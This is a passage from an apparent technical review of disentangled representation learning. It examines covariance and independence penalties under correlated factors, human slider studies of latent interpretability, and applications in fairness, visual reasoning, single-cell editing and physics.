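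The HFS penalty is computed on a batch of encoder means. For each pair of dimensions, it combines every value of one with every value of the other, measures how far each combination lies from the nearest actual code, and keeps the largest distance. Suppose two correlated factors fill a square, with few points in two of the corners. The true code has no large holes, but rotating it by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond and leaves the corners of the surrounding box empty, so the HFS penalty rises. The same rotation removes the covariance, so a covariance penalty favors the rotated code.

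The experiments covered more than 20,000 models and up to 14 correlation settings. The table gives the median DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, measured on test images whose factors are uncorrelated. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the correlation between the two factors in a pair is about 0.94. In the last column, one factor is correlated with all the others at $\sigma = 0.2$.

| Method | No correlation | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | One factor with all others |
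|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| HFS alone | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| β-TCVAE with HFS | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Correlating one pair of factors lowered scores only slightly on Shapes3D, but on dSprites it cut the β-VAE's score from 0.32 to about 0.10. The scores of the two total-correlation methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, fell as the number of correlated pairs grew. HFS's scores also fell, but they were higher than those of the total-correlation methods in most settings. On MPI3D, the best-tuned combinations of HFS with β-VAE or β-TCVAE set the weights of the original penalties to zero.

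HFS's own decline may come from combinations of factor values that are missing from the training data. At $\sigma=0.1$, every combination still has nonzero probability, but the opposite extremes of a correlated pair are more than $10^{21}$ times rarer than matching values. No training set contains them, so even a perfect code would have gaps in its support.

Roth and colleagues didn't test DIP-VAE. The results for β-TCVAE and FactorVAE are the closest, though indirect, evidence because the covariance penalty approximates total correlation when codes are nearly Gaussian.

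### Independence within groups of similar images

Another way to relax the requirement is to let two latents be dependent over the whole dataset, provided they're independent among images that share the same value of a factor. In the example with correlation 0.6, when foot length is fixed, the covariance between the latents is 0 for the true code, because $z_1$ no longer varies. It is −0.30 for the closest decorrelated code, because height still changes both latents. The conditional requirement therefore favors the true factors, whereas the ordinary covariance penalty favors the mixture.

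*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) found that minimising the mutual information between parts of the code lowered performance on correlated data, even when all the factors were labelled. Minimising the conditional mutual information instead gave codes that were robust to a change in the correlation. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) extends the conditional approach to correlations hidden inside a label. For instance, people may do the same activity in several ways, and the way they do it may depend on who they are. The parts of the code for activity and person then need to be independent among examples that share the same way of doing the activity, which the activity label alone doesn't identify.

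Disentanglement scores also need correcting when factors are correlated. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) built codes by hand in which each latent depended on exactly one factor, then made the factors dependent. The FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and modularity never reached their maximum under the strongest dependence, although the codes were perfect. Almudévar and Ortega propose replacing these scores with minimality, the share of a latent's information that concerns its main factor, and sufficiency, the share of a factor's information that its best latent contains.

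They then trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets and checked how well each score predicted the accuracy of a classifier that used a single latent and 1,000 labelled images. Sufficiency remained a good predictor as the factors became more dependent, while the other scores became much worse predictors. This partly follows from how sufficiency is defined, since it also measures how much one latent reveals about one factor. Both new scores can be computed only when the true factors are known.

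### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result on the Shapes3D benchmark with correlated pairs comes from a method that doesn't penalise dependence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) recombines parts of the codes of different images and rewards combinations that are still valid. DCI disentanglement was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs, where the best model in the HFS experiments reached 0.52. The paper calls this setting "0.1 correlation", but 0.1 is the value of $\sigma$, so the correlation is very strong. The newer study used three seeds, and the uncorrelated score had a standard deviation of 0.11, so the 0.04 drop could be chance. The gap to 0.52 is too large to be chance, although the two studies used different networks.

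*A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps an independence penalty but applies it only between groups of latents, allowing any dependence within a group. Correlated factors such as foot length and height could then share a group, but the individual latents in that group might not be interpretable on their own.

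*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) uses known quantities, such as the measured properties of galaxies, as labels. One part of its objective ties each of the first few latents to its own label, and another penalises that latent's correlation with the other labels. If two labels have a correlation of 0.6, a latent that equals the first also has a correlation of 0.6 with the second, so the two parts can't both be fully satisfied.

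Of all these controlled tests, only the one by Träuble and colleagues included the covariance penalty itself.

### When the correlation is an accident of sampling

Defenders of decorrelation can answer that some correlations should be removed. If smiling and sex are correlated only because of who chose the photographs, the correlation won't hold in the next collection, and a feature that relies on it will mislead people there. In medical imaging, a disease may be correlated with patients' sex for biological reasons or because of how a study selected its patients, as *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) notes. In the second case, a model that diagnoses the disease by recognising sex has learned a shortcut.

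Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested penalties of this kind on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They trained classifiers using labels for both the target and the confounder (in the X-rays, fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex). The latent code had one block for each label, and the penalty reduced the dependence between blocks. The methods improved classification when the training data contained strong spurious correlations. The best ones also rebalanced the data by oversampling rare label combinations, and did better than rebalancing alone. One of the penalties, maximum mean discrepancy, compares only the distributions of the two blocks, so it would be zero if the blocks were identical.

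The argument is right about the goal, but it doesn't justify using a covariance penalty on the biased data as they are. Return to the correlation of 0.6 and suppose that it is purely an accident of sampling. A feature for $s_1$ that has no covariance with $s_2$ in this sample is

$$z = \frac{s_1 - 0.6\,s_2}{0.8}.$$

In a balanced collection, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are unrelated, this feature has a correlation of −0.51 with $s_2$. The penalty removes the accidental correlation from the features in the training sample, but in doing so it introduces an opposite correlation in every sample where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are unrelated.

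Rebalancing avoids this by first removing the covariance between the true factors from the training data, so the penalty no longer conflicts with them. This may be why combining rebalancing with the penalty worked best for Müller and Berens. But oversampling needs labels for both factors, and it can only repeat combinations already in the dataset.

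## Studies of whether people understand the latents

Few researchers have directly tested whether latents are interpretable by observing how well people can use them. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of the metrics, recounts that the field first judged disentanglement by visual inspection and later by numerical scores, neither of which requires study participants. The main study that did test latents with people is *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, by Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021).

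### Rebuilding an image with sliders

In their task, a participant sees two images and one slider for each latent dimension. The same decoder generates both images, usually from the codes of two held-out examples. Moving a slider immediately changes the first image, which the participant tries to match to the second. A readout shows how closely the two agree. The participant solves the question by reaching 90% agreement (75% for handwritten digits) and may skip it after trying for 30 seconds (45 for digits).

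Someone who knows that one slider controls size and another moves the shape sideways should finish faster than someone who has to work by trial and error. Even someone who understands every slider has to make the final adjustments carefully. By the paper's formula, a dSprites square 12 pixels wide has to be within about one pixel of its target to reach 90%, if everything else already matches.

The study used dSprites, the MNIST handwritten digits and artificial curves called Sinelines. Each curve is a straight line plus a sine wave, and its five factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. On dSprites and Sinelines, participants worked with three models, each with five latents: a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "true generator", whose sliders control the real factors.

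Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people online for the artificial data and split them between two datasets and three tasks, so only 15 people did the slider task on each dataset. They answered five questions per model. Another 105 people worked on digits, 15 for each of seven models. The researchers also asked 3 students to think aloud while working on the artificial data, and 10 while working on the digits.

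### Results on shapes and curves

The completion rate is the share of questions a participant solved, given here as a mean and standard deviation across participants. Participants rated difficulty from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard).

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Completion rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 ± 0.19 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 ± 0.33 | 6.2 |
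| dSprites | True generator | 1.00 | 0.75 ± 0.26 | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 ± 0.26 | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 4.1 |
| Curves | True generator | 1.00 | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 4.0 |

On both datasets, people solved more questions with the models that had higher DCI scores. This is the best evidence that a disentanglement score tracks something people can use, but it comes from six models, two of which have perfect scores by construction.

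The spreads are also wide. Because the researchers ran 435 statistical tests, they lowered their significance threshold to 0.00011. The gap between the autoencoder and the true generator was significant on both datasets, but the VAE's gaps were not. On dSprites, the VAE's p-values were 0.0009 against the autoencoder and 0.003 against the true generator. The correction is strict, and a p-value of 0.0009 would be fairly convincing in a study with a single comparison. But on dSprites the VAE had no advantage over the autoencoder in the error people accumulated while they worked.

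The two VAEs had the same DCI score, yet people found the one trained on dSprites much harder. Comments from the think-aloud sessions may explain the difference. The VAE trained on the curves had separate sliders for slope and height. On dSprites, one participant said that two of the sliders were "moving the object in the diagonal way" and found this confusing, partly because the movement was also nonlinear. As the earlier example of diagonal axes would suggest, this participant could name what the sliders did but still had to experiment to get the shape where it belonged. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people who can name what a dimension does may still struggle to control the output with it.

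### Results on handwritten digits

MNIST has no list of true factors, so nobody can compute DCI for it. On this dataset, Ross and colleagues added InfoGAN, a disentanglement method based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), and two versions of β-TCVAE, which penalises total correlation. One version was partly supervised, receiving the digit's label in training, and people could choose the digit with a row of buttons.

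| Model, five continuous latents | Completion rate | Difficulty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 ± 0.23 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 0.40 ± 0.31 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 ± 0.31 | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE, partly supervised | 0.73 ± 0.24 | 3.4 | 20.8 |

The study did not include DIP-VAE, so the most relevant comparison for covariance penalties is between the plain VAE and β-TCVAE, the closest method to DIP-VAE in the study. Its setting of β = 10 corresponds to a $\lambda_{od}$ of a little over 2 by the earlier conversion. The two models differed by 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.43, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The penalty therefore probably helped, but 15 people per model were too few to estimate precisely how much. Adding labels produced the largest drop in difficulty.

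β-TCVAE may also have had an easier task. Ross and colleagues considered the possibility that people never understood any model and simply stumbled on the answer sooner when a model could draw fewer kinds of image. β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error, which suggests a narrower range of images, and the target is always one of the model's own images. The researchers reply that the partly supervised model reconstructs better than β-TCVAE and still did better with people, and that the true generator of the curves has no reconstruction error at all. Those cases show that a narrow range can't explain everything. They don't rule it out for β-TCVAE against the VAE, and the same doubt would hang over a DIP-VAE with a heavy penalty, since heavy penalties also made reconstructions worse.

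Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven digit questions, which removed far more people from the hard models. With ten latents, they kept 42% of participants for the autoencoder and 88% for the partly supervised model. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower the autoencoder's completion rate from 0.35 to about 0.15 and the partly supervised model's from 0.71 to about 0.63, so the published gap between the two is probably too small.

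A more basic limit is that the study tested only one trained network for each kind of model. Scores varied a lot between seeds in the benchmark by Locatello and colleagues, so a different seed could have changed the order of the closer results.

### What people called the sliders

The ten think-aloud participants could type a name beside each slider. Hardly anyone named the autoencoder's latents. Everyone named at least one latent of each β-TCVAE, but the names often disagreed for the version trained without labels. Four people each gave the same slider a different name, "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Names such as "0-1" fit Kalinin's argument that one latent can carry both the class and something continuous. The names agreed much better for the partly supervised model. People recognised the digit buttons, and all five names for one slider referred to rotation or skew.

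With ten latents, participants marked three of the unsupervised β-TCVAE's sliders as "nothing" or "ignore". These were its passive dimensions, which are quick to dismiss. DIP-VAE-I penalises passive dimensions, so it would tend to make those three encode something, and participants would have more to learn. That could make the model harder to understand, because agreement that they understood many of the dimensions fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5 when the partly supervised model went from five latents to ten.

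The sessions also showed that people could complete the task without understanding the model, so completion rates include some successes without understanding. People who couldn't make sense of a model moved one slider at a time and watched the agreement readout until it peaked. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. Eight of the ten participants also complained that the readout didn't match how similar the digits looked to them.

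### Why guessing from pictures failed

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a more conventional test, in which participants saw an image and guessed whether one hidden latent was low, medium or high. As a guide, the screen showed either latent traversals or example images for each level. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33.

| Data and visual aid | Autoencoder | VAE | True generator |
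|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, examples | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| dSprites, traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Curves, examples | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

None of the differences passed the corrected threshold, and on the curves the entangled autoencoder did better than the true factors. The think-aloud participants said they could answer without working out what a latent meant, by looking for the picture most like the one in the question. This was sometimes trivially easy for the autoencoder, whose "high" and "low" examples showed little variety.

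People also struggled to identify some of the true factors. Rotation is circular, so its "low" and "high" examples were almost indistinguishable, and accuracy for such factors fell towards chance. Layout also affected accuracy. People did badly on horizontal position when the traversal also ran horizontally across the page, but were almost perfect on vertical position.

Participants also rated whether each dial "makes sense" on a five-point scale. For dSprites traversals, the average ratings were 3.4 for the autoencoder, 3.6 for the VAE and 3.4 for the true generator, so they didn't distinguish a badly entangled code from a perfect one. This is a problem for papers that use traversal pictures as evidence, because that evidence depends on readers feeling that a row of images makes sense.

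The task differs somewhat from what a reader does, since guessing a value is not the same as naming a dimension. Researchers have also usually chosen which rows to print and suggested a name for each, which makes a convincing picture easier to produce and gives the reader less chance to find it wrong. The same caution applies to the judgements that Kumar et al. and Fil et al. made by eye from their own traversals.

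Images that update as people work may not be enough for them to understand the latents either. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) asked 138 people to do a similar reconstruction task with StyleGAN2, a model that generates photographs of faces. Each person used between 1 and 10 sliders, both with and without five preview images along each slider. The previews amount to a traversal that updates as the person works. The study dropped the agreement readout because some of Ross's participants had relied on it and ignored the sliders. More sliders made the task significantly harder. The previews led to more goal-directed moves, but the study found no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate. Previews alone were not always enough for people to understand a slider.

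### Has anyone tested a covariance penalty on people?

A limited search for human studies from 2022 to 2026 found none that tests a covariance penalty. Dang and colleagues ran a related study, though it wasn't designed to test decorrelation. Their sliders were principal components of StyleGAN2's internal code, which are uncorrelated by construction, and people still struggled to interpret some of them. But the study had no correlated sliders for comparison, so it can't show whether decorrelation helped or hurt.

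An earlier paper, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), used DIP-VAE itself and ran a study with people, but on different data. It aimed to explain an image classifier's decisions by naming what would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. The skin lesion images had no labelled attributes, so Luss and colleagues trained a DIP-VAE with 32 latents, looked at the traversals and picked ten latents that seemed to show size, roundness, darkness or border definition. An explanation could then be that the classifier would have called a melanoma a harmless mole if the lesion had been rounder. For clothing images they chose four latents, including sleeve length and heel length.

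The 200 people in their survey saw only faces, for which the method used a GAN and classifiers trained on CelebA's labels. They rated the explanations as slightly more useful than two established alternatives. Nobody outside the research team was asked to recognise "roundness" in the DIP-VAE's latents or predict what would happen when one of them changed.

The other recent studies concern different kinds of model:

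- *GANravel* (2023) gave people a tool for separating the directions of a GAN themselves. Participants found directions in every task and rated the tool, so the study concerns what people can build with help, and says little about codes that come out of training.
- *InfoDisent* (2024) explains image classifiers by separating the information in their internal channels. In one of its studies, with 60 people per dataset, participants saw explanations for the two likeliest classes and had to tell which one the model had chosen. They did significantly better than chance.
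- *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) separates features in models that handle images and text. Its three surveys, with 21 to 23 people each, asked which of two explanations people preferred, which concepts fitted an image, and how good some descriptions were. A person can answer all of these without ever using a feature to predict anything.

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for video and other sequences, argues that assigning latents to factors by hand is slow and can lower performance. It automates the step with labels or a pretrained judge, which on one model raised one score from 0.69 to 0.70 and another from 0.67 to 0.71. The procedure can find which latents carry a factor, but it doesn't test whether a person could use them.

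### Concepts that belong to the person who looks

People may disagree about what a slider does because the latent code is flawed or because they think in different concepts. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) builds a theory on the second possibility. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand an explanation, but the word would confuse a patient. The factors that generate the data also need not match the concepts people use. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people judge ripeness by redness.

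They picture understanding as a game of transferring names. A person has one knob for each of their own concepts and watches the machine's code while turning them. If turning the "size" knob moves one latent in a way the person can follow, that latent can take the name "size". Marconato and colleagues call a code aligned with the person when two conditions hold:

- Each latent depends on only one of the person's concepts.
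- On average, the latent only rises or only falls as that concept increases.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so a disentangled representation can still fail the second. The scrambled position code described earlier is an example.

The second condition conflicts with the covariance penalty when several latents encode the same concept. Any two latents that steadily rise or fall with the same concept must be correlated, because whenever the concept is high, both are shifted in a consistent direction. Marconato and colleagues regard such duplicates as harmless, since a person can trace each copy back to the same concept. A covariance penalty discourages these duplicates but allows a pair like position and its square, where the second latent falls and then rises again and so fails the condition. If a ten-dimensional code has no covariance between its dimensions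 and the person has five concepts, at most five of the latents can be aligned. If the penalty keeps the other five active, as DIP-VAE-I tends to do, they will be hard to name.

Statistics of the code also cannot show which concepts a person uses. Suppose the height and width of skin lesions vary independently, with equal spread on a logarithmic scale. One doctor thinks in terms of height and width, another in terms of area and elongation. Log area is the sum of log height and log width, and log elongation is their difference. Both pairs of logarithms have zero covariance, and if they are Gaussian, both have zero total correlation. A code aligned with one doctor's concepts mixes the other's, and a penalty computed from the code alone does not depend on which doctor will use it.

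Even if all this is true, decorrelation could still be useful in practice. People share many concepts, as the agreement over "rotation" and "digit" in the think-aloud sessions suggests, and a training method might happen to favour the common ones. Whether it does has to be tested, and the theory does not include any experiments with people.

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that an inattentive or overloaded person can misread a perfectly aligned code. This may partly explain why people failed a quarter of the dSprites questions even when the sliders controlled the true factors. They also say that approximate alignment can be enough, and only for the concepts that an explanation mentions.

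Measuring alignment requires labels that reflect the particular person's concepts. A version of DCI with a linear probe is one way to measure it, but this misses monotonic relations that aren't linear. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the two conditions for alignment separately. Crowd workers can't supply the labels for work such as medical diagnosis, and labels in existing datasets may mix several people's meanings. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels first, then adjusting the code with a few labels from the person who will use it.

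## Use in later tasks, science and software

A program can use a latent dimension even if no person can name what it represents. If separating the factors makes a code easier to work with, it should help when someone trains a classifier on the code, solves puzzles with it or edits data through it. In their large benchmark, Locatello and colleagues found that separating the factors did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed to predict them. Two other studies from 2019 used tasks that depend more on how a code arranges its information, and both included the two versions of DIP-VAE.

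### Fairness towards a factor nobody recorded

In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) tested whether disentangled codes lead to fairer predictions. A classifier predicts a target factor, and its predictions should not depend on a second, sensitive factor. They judged fairness by demographic parity, which requires the classifier to give each answer at the same rate for every value of the sensitive factor. The two factors are independent in the data, and the classifier is not told which factor is sensitive.

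Predictions can be unfair even then. Suppose half of all people wear a hat, half have long hair, and the two are unrelated. A blurry photograph shows only whether the ears are covered, by either a hat or long hair. Two thirds of the people with covered ears wear a hat. A classifier that follows these odds predicts a hat for two thirds of long-haired people, whose ears are always covered, but for only one third of short-haired people. The researchers prove that even a perfect model of the target given the image can violate demographic parity. They add that in such cases there may be no code that allows predictions that are both good and fair.

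They measured unfairness as the average total variation distance between the classifier's predictions overall and its predictions at each value of the sensitive factor. In the hat example, the classifier predicts a hat half the time overall, so the distance is 1/6, or about 17%. They took 12,600 trained models from the benchmark, covering all eight of its datasets except MPI3D. They used every pair of factors as target and sensitive factor, and trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled images. On five of the seven datasets, the unfairness of some codes reached 15% to 25%.

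Codes with higher disentanglement scores tended to give fairer predictions on every dataset. This held for every score except modularity and was strongest for DCI disentanglement. Accuracy explains part of the link, because codes with higher scores usually allow more accurate predictions, and a classifier that is always right is fair when the target and the sensitive factor are independent. The researchers therefore compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. The link became weaker but mostly remained, except for MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement on SmallNORB and the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D.

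They also found a way to pick a fairer model without knowing the sensitive factor. Among models trained on the same dataset with the same seed, the one that predicted the target most accurately was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

This evidence is indirect for the covariance penalty. The study pooled models from six methods and related their disentanglement scores to fairness, so it doesn't show that any particular training term made predictions fairer. Locatello and colleagues warn that a different collection of models might show a different relationship. The study's factors are also independent, which suits methods that decorrelate the latents. If the target and the sensitive factor had a correlation of 0.6, even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity, and giving each factor its own latent would not change that.

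### Visual puzzles

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, used a harder task, modelled on the Raven's matrices of intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the bottom-right one missing, plus six candidates to fill the gap. One, two or three factors, such as colour and size, stay constant along each row, and the right candidate continues the pattern. Random guessing succeeds 17% of the time.

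"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" reports results from 360 encoders trained on Shapes3D and a modified dSprites, using six methods, six penalty strengths and five random seeds. Ten puzzle-solving networks were then trained on top of each frozen encoder. These networks compare the codes of the images in pairs and score each candidate answer. After 100,000 training steps, their accuracy averaged about 80% on dSprites and 90% on Shapes3D.

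During the first 20,000 steps, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles, DCI disentanglement slightly less so, and MIG and SAP only weakly. Reconstruction error was a much poorer guide at this stage. This pattern makes sense because the network has to notice which factors stay the same from one image to the next. That is easy if each latent follows a single factor, and the network loses little if a factor occupies two latents, which lowers MIG and SAP scores. The splitting that DIP-VAE-I encourages might therefore do little harm here, although the study doesn't report results for each method separately.

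By 100,000 steps the link between disentanglement and accuracy had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. Disentanglement thus helped the networks learn faster without clearly changing their final accuracy. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so even the early phase in which disentanglement helped took 640,000 puzzles. A covariance penalty heavy enough to blur the reconstructions could reduce later accuracy by more than it improves early accuracy.

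A follow-up, *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), repeated the Shapes3D experiment with models that learn from pairs of images sharing some of their factors. The benefit again appeared only at low sample sizes. At those sizes, the models' training loss on the pairs predicted puzzle accuracy well, so researchers could choose a good model without knowing the true factors.

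### Editing cells

In *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used measurements of gene activity in individual cells to test whether someone can change one property of an example and leave the rest alone, and whether the change still works for a combination of properties absent from training. Neither of the previous two studies tested these questions.

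The scCBGM model splits the code into two blocks. Each number in the first represents a known concept and is trained to match a label, such as the cell's type or whether it received a drug. The second, with 128 numbers by default, encodes everything else. The penalty is the squared covariance between the two blocks, as in the 2014 work on faces by Cheung and colleagues. To edit a cell, a user encodes it, changes the value of a concept and decodes the result.

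One dataset contains immune cells from blood, some treated with interferon beta, a signalling protein. The researchers withheld the treated cells of one subtype from training, then edited untreated cells of that subtype to "treated" to predict the missing population. They measured the distance between the predicted and real populations and divided it by the distance from the real population to its nearest match in the training data. A ratio below 1 means the prediction was closer to the real population than the nearest match was.

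The ablation on these data is the clearest test of a covariance-type penalty in any of these applications. It varied the penalty, the form of each concept (a single number or a vector), and whether the decoder received the concepts at every layer. The ratios below are averages over 14 subtypes, and lower is better.

| Form of concept | Concepts at every layer | No penalty | Cosine penalty | Cross-covariance penalty |
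|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | yes | 3.68 | 3.78 | 0.60 |
| Single number | no | 4.04 | 2.27 | 0.56 |
| Vector | yes | 4.25 | 4.36 | 5.67 |
| Vector | no | 3.58 | 3.21 | 3.31 |

The penalty made a very large difference with single-number concepts. In the version the researchers adopted (the top row), it lowered the ratio for all 14 subtypes and raised the number of subtypes with a ratio below 1 from 4 to 11. With vector concepts it helped slightly or made results worse, so its benefit depends on the rest of the design. The table doesn't support the paper's claim that these data confirm the need to feed concepts to every decoder layer, because the model without that feature has the best average.

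On synthetic data, where the true edited cell is known, replacing the cosine penalty with cross-covariance lowered the squared error only slightly, from 0.1989 to 0.1966. The ablation did not include a model without a penalty. Real data allow only comparisons between populations, because nobody can measure the same cell both treated and untreated. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that accurate predictions for a population don't guarantee accurate predictions for individual cells.

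They also checked for leakage, meaning information about a known concept that ends up in the unknown block. When the model had no concept for treatment, a logistic regression could predict treatment from the unknown block almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999 (0.5 is chance). When treatment was a known concept, the area fell to 0.558.

That result is limited evidence, because the test can find only the kind of leakage that the penalty removes. If a yes-or-no label has zero covariance with every number in a block, the treated and untreated cells have the same average code, and the best logistic regression gives the block no weight. Both the penalty and the test would miss a treatment that changed the spread of the codes but not their average.

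Their other check is more convincing because it tests the edited cells directly. They set untreated cells to "treated" and ran classifiers on the result. The average score for treatment rose from at most 0.02 to 1.00 in every cell type, while the score for the correct cell type changed little (from 0.983 to 0.977 for B cells, and from 0.718 to 0.691 for CD8 T cells).

In this model, the labels determine which concepts the latents represent, and the penalty keeps that match accurate by preventing the rest of the code from carrying the same information. The model can combine known concepts in new ways, but it can't edit a concept that had no labels in training.

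In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) work with similar data but use no covariance penalty. They separate what is common to all experimental conditions from what is specific to one. They train a classifier to predict the condition from the shared part, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. They criticise some earlier methods for independence assumptions that don't match how the data arise. Their model still assumes that the two parts are independent of each other, but lets the specific part depend on the condition.

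### Names taken from known physics

Two projects from Argonne National Laboratory also start from known quantities. The model of Ganguli and colleagues ties each of its first few latents to a known parameter and leaves the rest free. It penalizes correlations between powers of the variables as well as between the variables themselves, so it would penalize a free latent that encoded the square of a known parameter, which an ordinary covariance penalty misses. A free latent that encoded the product of two known parameters could still go unpenalized.

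Their main test used simulated telescope images of galaxies with five known parameters: brightness, radius, two components of gravitational shear (a slight distortion of the galaxy's shape) and telescope blur. They scored the codes with SAP and with a new metric that divides each parameter's largest correlation with any latent by the sum of its correlations with all latents.

| Model | Labels in training | New metric | SAP |
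|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | none | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| IDVAE, an earlier method that uses labels | all five | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Aux-VAE, their own model | all five | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The comparison with β-VAE mostly measures the value of labels, since β-VAE had none. The new metric also rewards the correlations that Aux-VAE's training loss directly targets. The comparison with IDVAE is fairer, although the two models differ in more than their penalties.

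In the more revealing experiment, the model received labels for only the radius and the two shear components, and the named latents followed them closely. Brightness, which had no label, was spread over several free latents. This was partly by design, because the loss does not restrict dependence among the free latents. Still, only the labelled part of the code was clean and readable. The researchers leave tests on real observations for later.

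*Disentangled Deep Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems* applies the same kind of model to inverse problems, which involve inferring a cause from an observed effect, with a measure of uncertainty. The examples were a heated plate with unknown conductivity, measured at 34 points, and a plate with an unknown heat source, measured at 202 points. The trained decoder restricts the candidate answers to patterns like those in the training data. Four latents represent known parameters, such as the position, width and strength of the source.

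| Problem | Prior | Error in the recovered field | Share of the field inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity | Aux-VAE | 0.358 | 0.969 |
| Conductivity | Plain VAE | 0.350 | 0.955 |
| Heat source | Aux-VAE | 1.455 | 0.944 |
| Heat source | Plain VAE | 1.729 | 0.677 |

For the heat source, the plain VAE was badly overconfident, with about a third of the true values outside its 95% intervals. The structured model fixed this and recovered all four source parameters to within its stated uncertainty. For conductivity, the two models did about equally well. Each problem had only one test case. The structured model differs from the plain one in its labels, prior and penalties, so the gain cannot be attributed to decorrelation alone.

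The researchers also measured how well the separation held when they inferred parameters from measurements. For a given set of measurements, the inferred value of a named parameter had a correlation of up to 0.57 with a free latent on the conductivity problem and up to 0.47 on the heat source problem. They attribute this to the penalties acting on the encoder's output, since the decoder can still respond to a named latent and a free one in overlapping ways. They suggest adding a penalty that makes the two groups of latents change the output in perpendicular directions, much like the orthogonality condition in the theory of Simon and colleagues.

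### A crash landing on water, without labels

Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, come closer to the original hope, because their method has no labels. They wanted a compact and readable description of the forces on an aircraft's fuselage during ditching, an emergency landing on water. Their "uncorrelated autoencoder" has no encoder noise and no KL term. For $m$ latents, its loss is the reconstruction error plus

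$$\frac{\nu}{m^2}\,\|R - I\|_F^2,$$

where $R$ is the correlation matrix of the codes in a minibatch, $\nu$ is the weight, and the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. Using correlations closes the shrinking loophole in the covariance penalty.

The comparison measures decorrelation carefully. On data from 323 simulated landings, the determinant of the latent correlation matrix was 0.014 for an ordinary autoencoder with ten latents. This would mean a total correlation of about 2.1 nats if the latents were Gaussian. At all but the two smallest weights, the penalty raised the determinant to nearly 1, which means the latents had almost no linear dependence. A β-VAE learned to reconstruct the data only when β was 0.00001 or less, and its reconstruction error was always higher than the uncorrelated autoencoder's.

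To see what the latents represent, Schwarz and colleagues varied the four most active latents one at a time, decoded the results and matched them by eye to phases of the landing. Positive values of one latent looked like the late phase, and a second latent seemed to cover the first impact and the spreading load just after it. They then set single latents to zero for one test landing. Removing the "late" latent spoiled the reconstruction of the 16th time step but not the 10th, and removing the "early" latent did the reverse. This supports the labels, but the test covers only two latents and two moments of one landing. They didn't examine the ordinary autoencoder's latents in this way, so it is unknown whether decorrelation made the phases easier to find.

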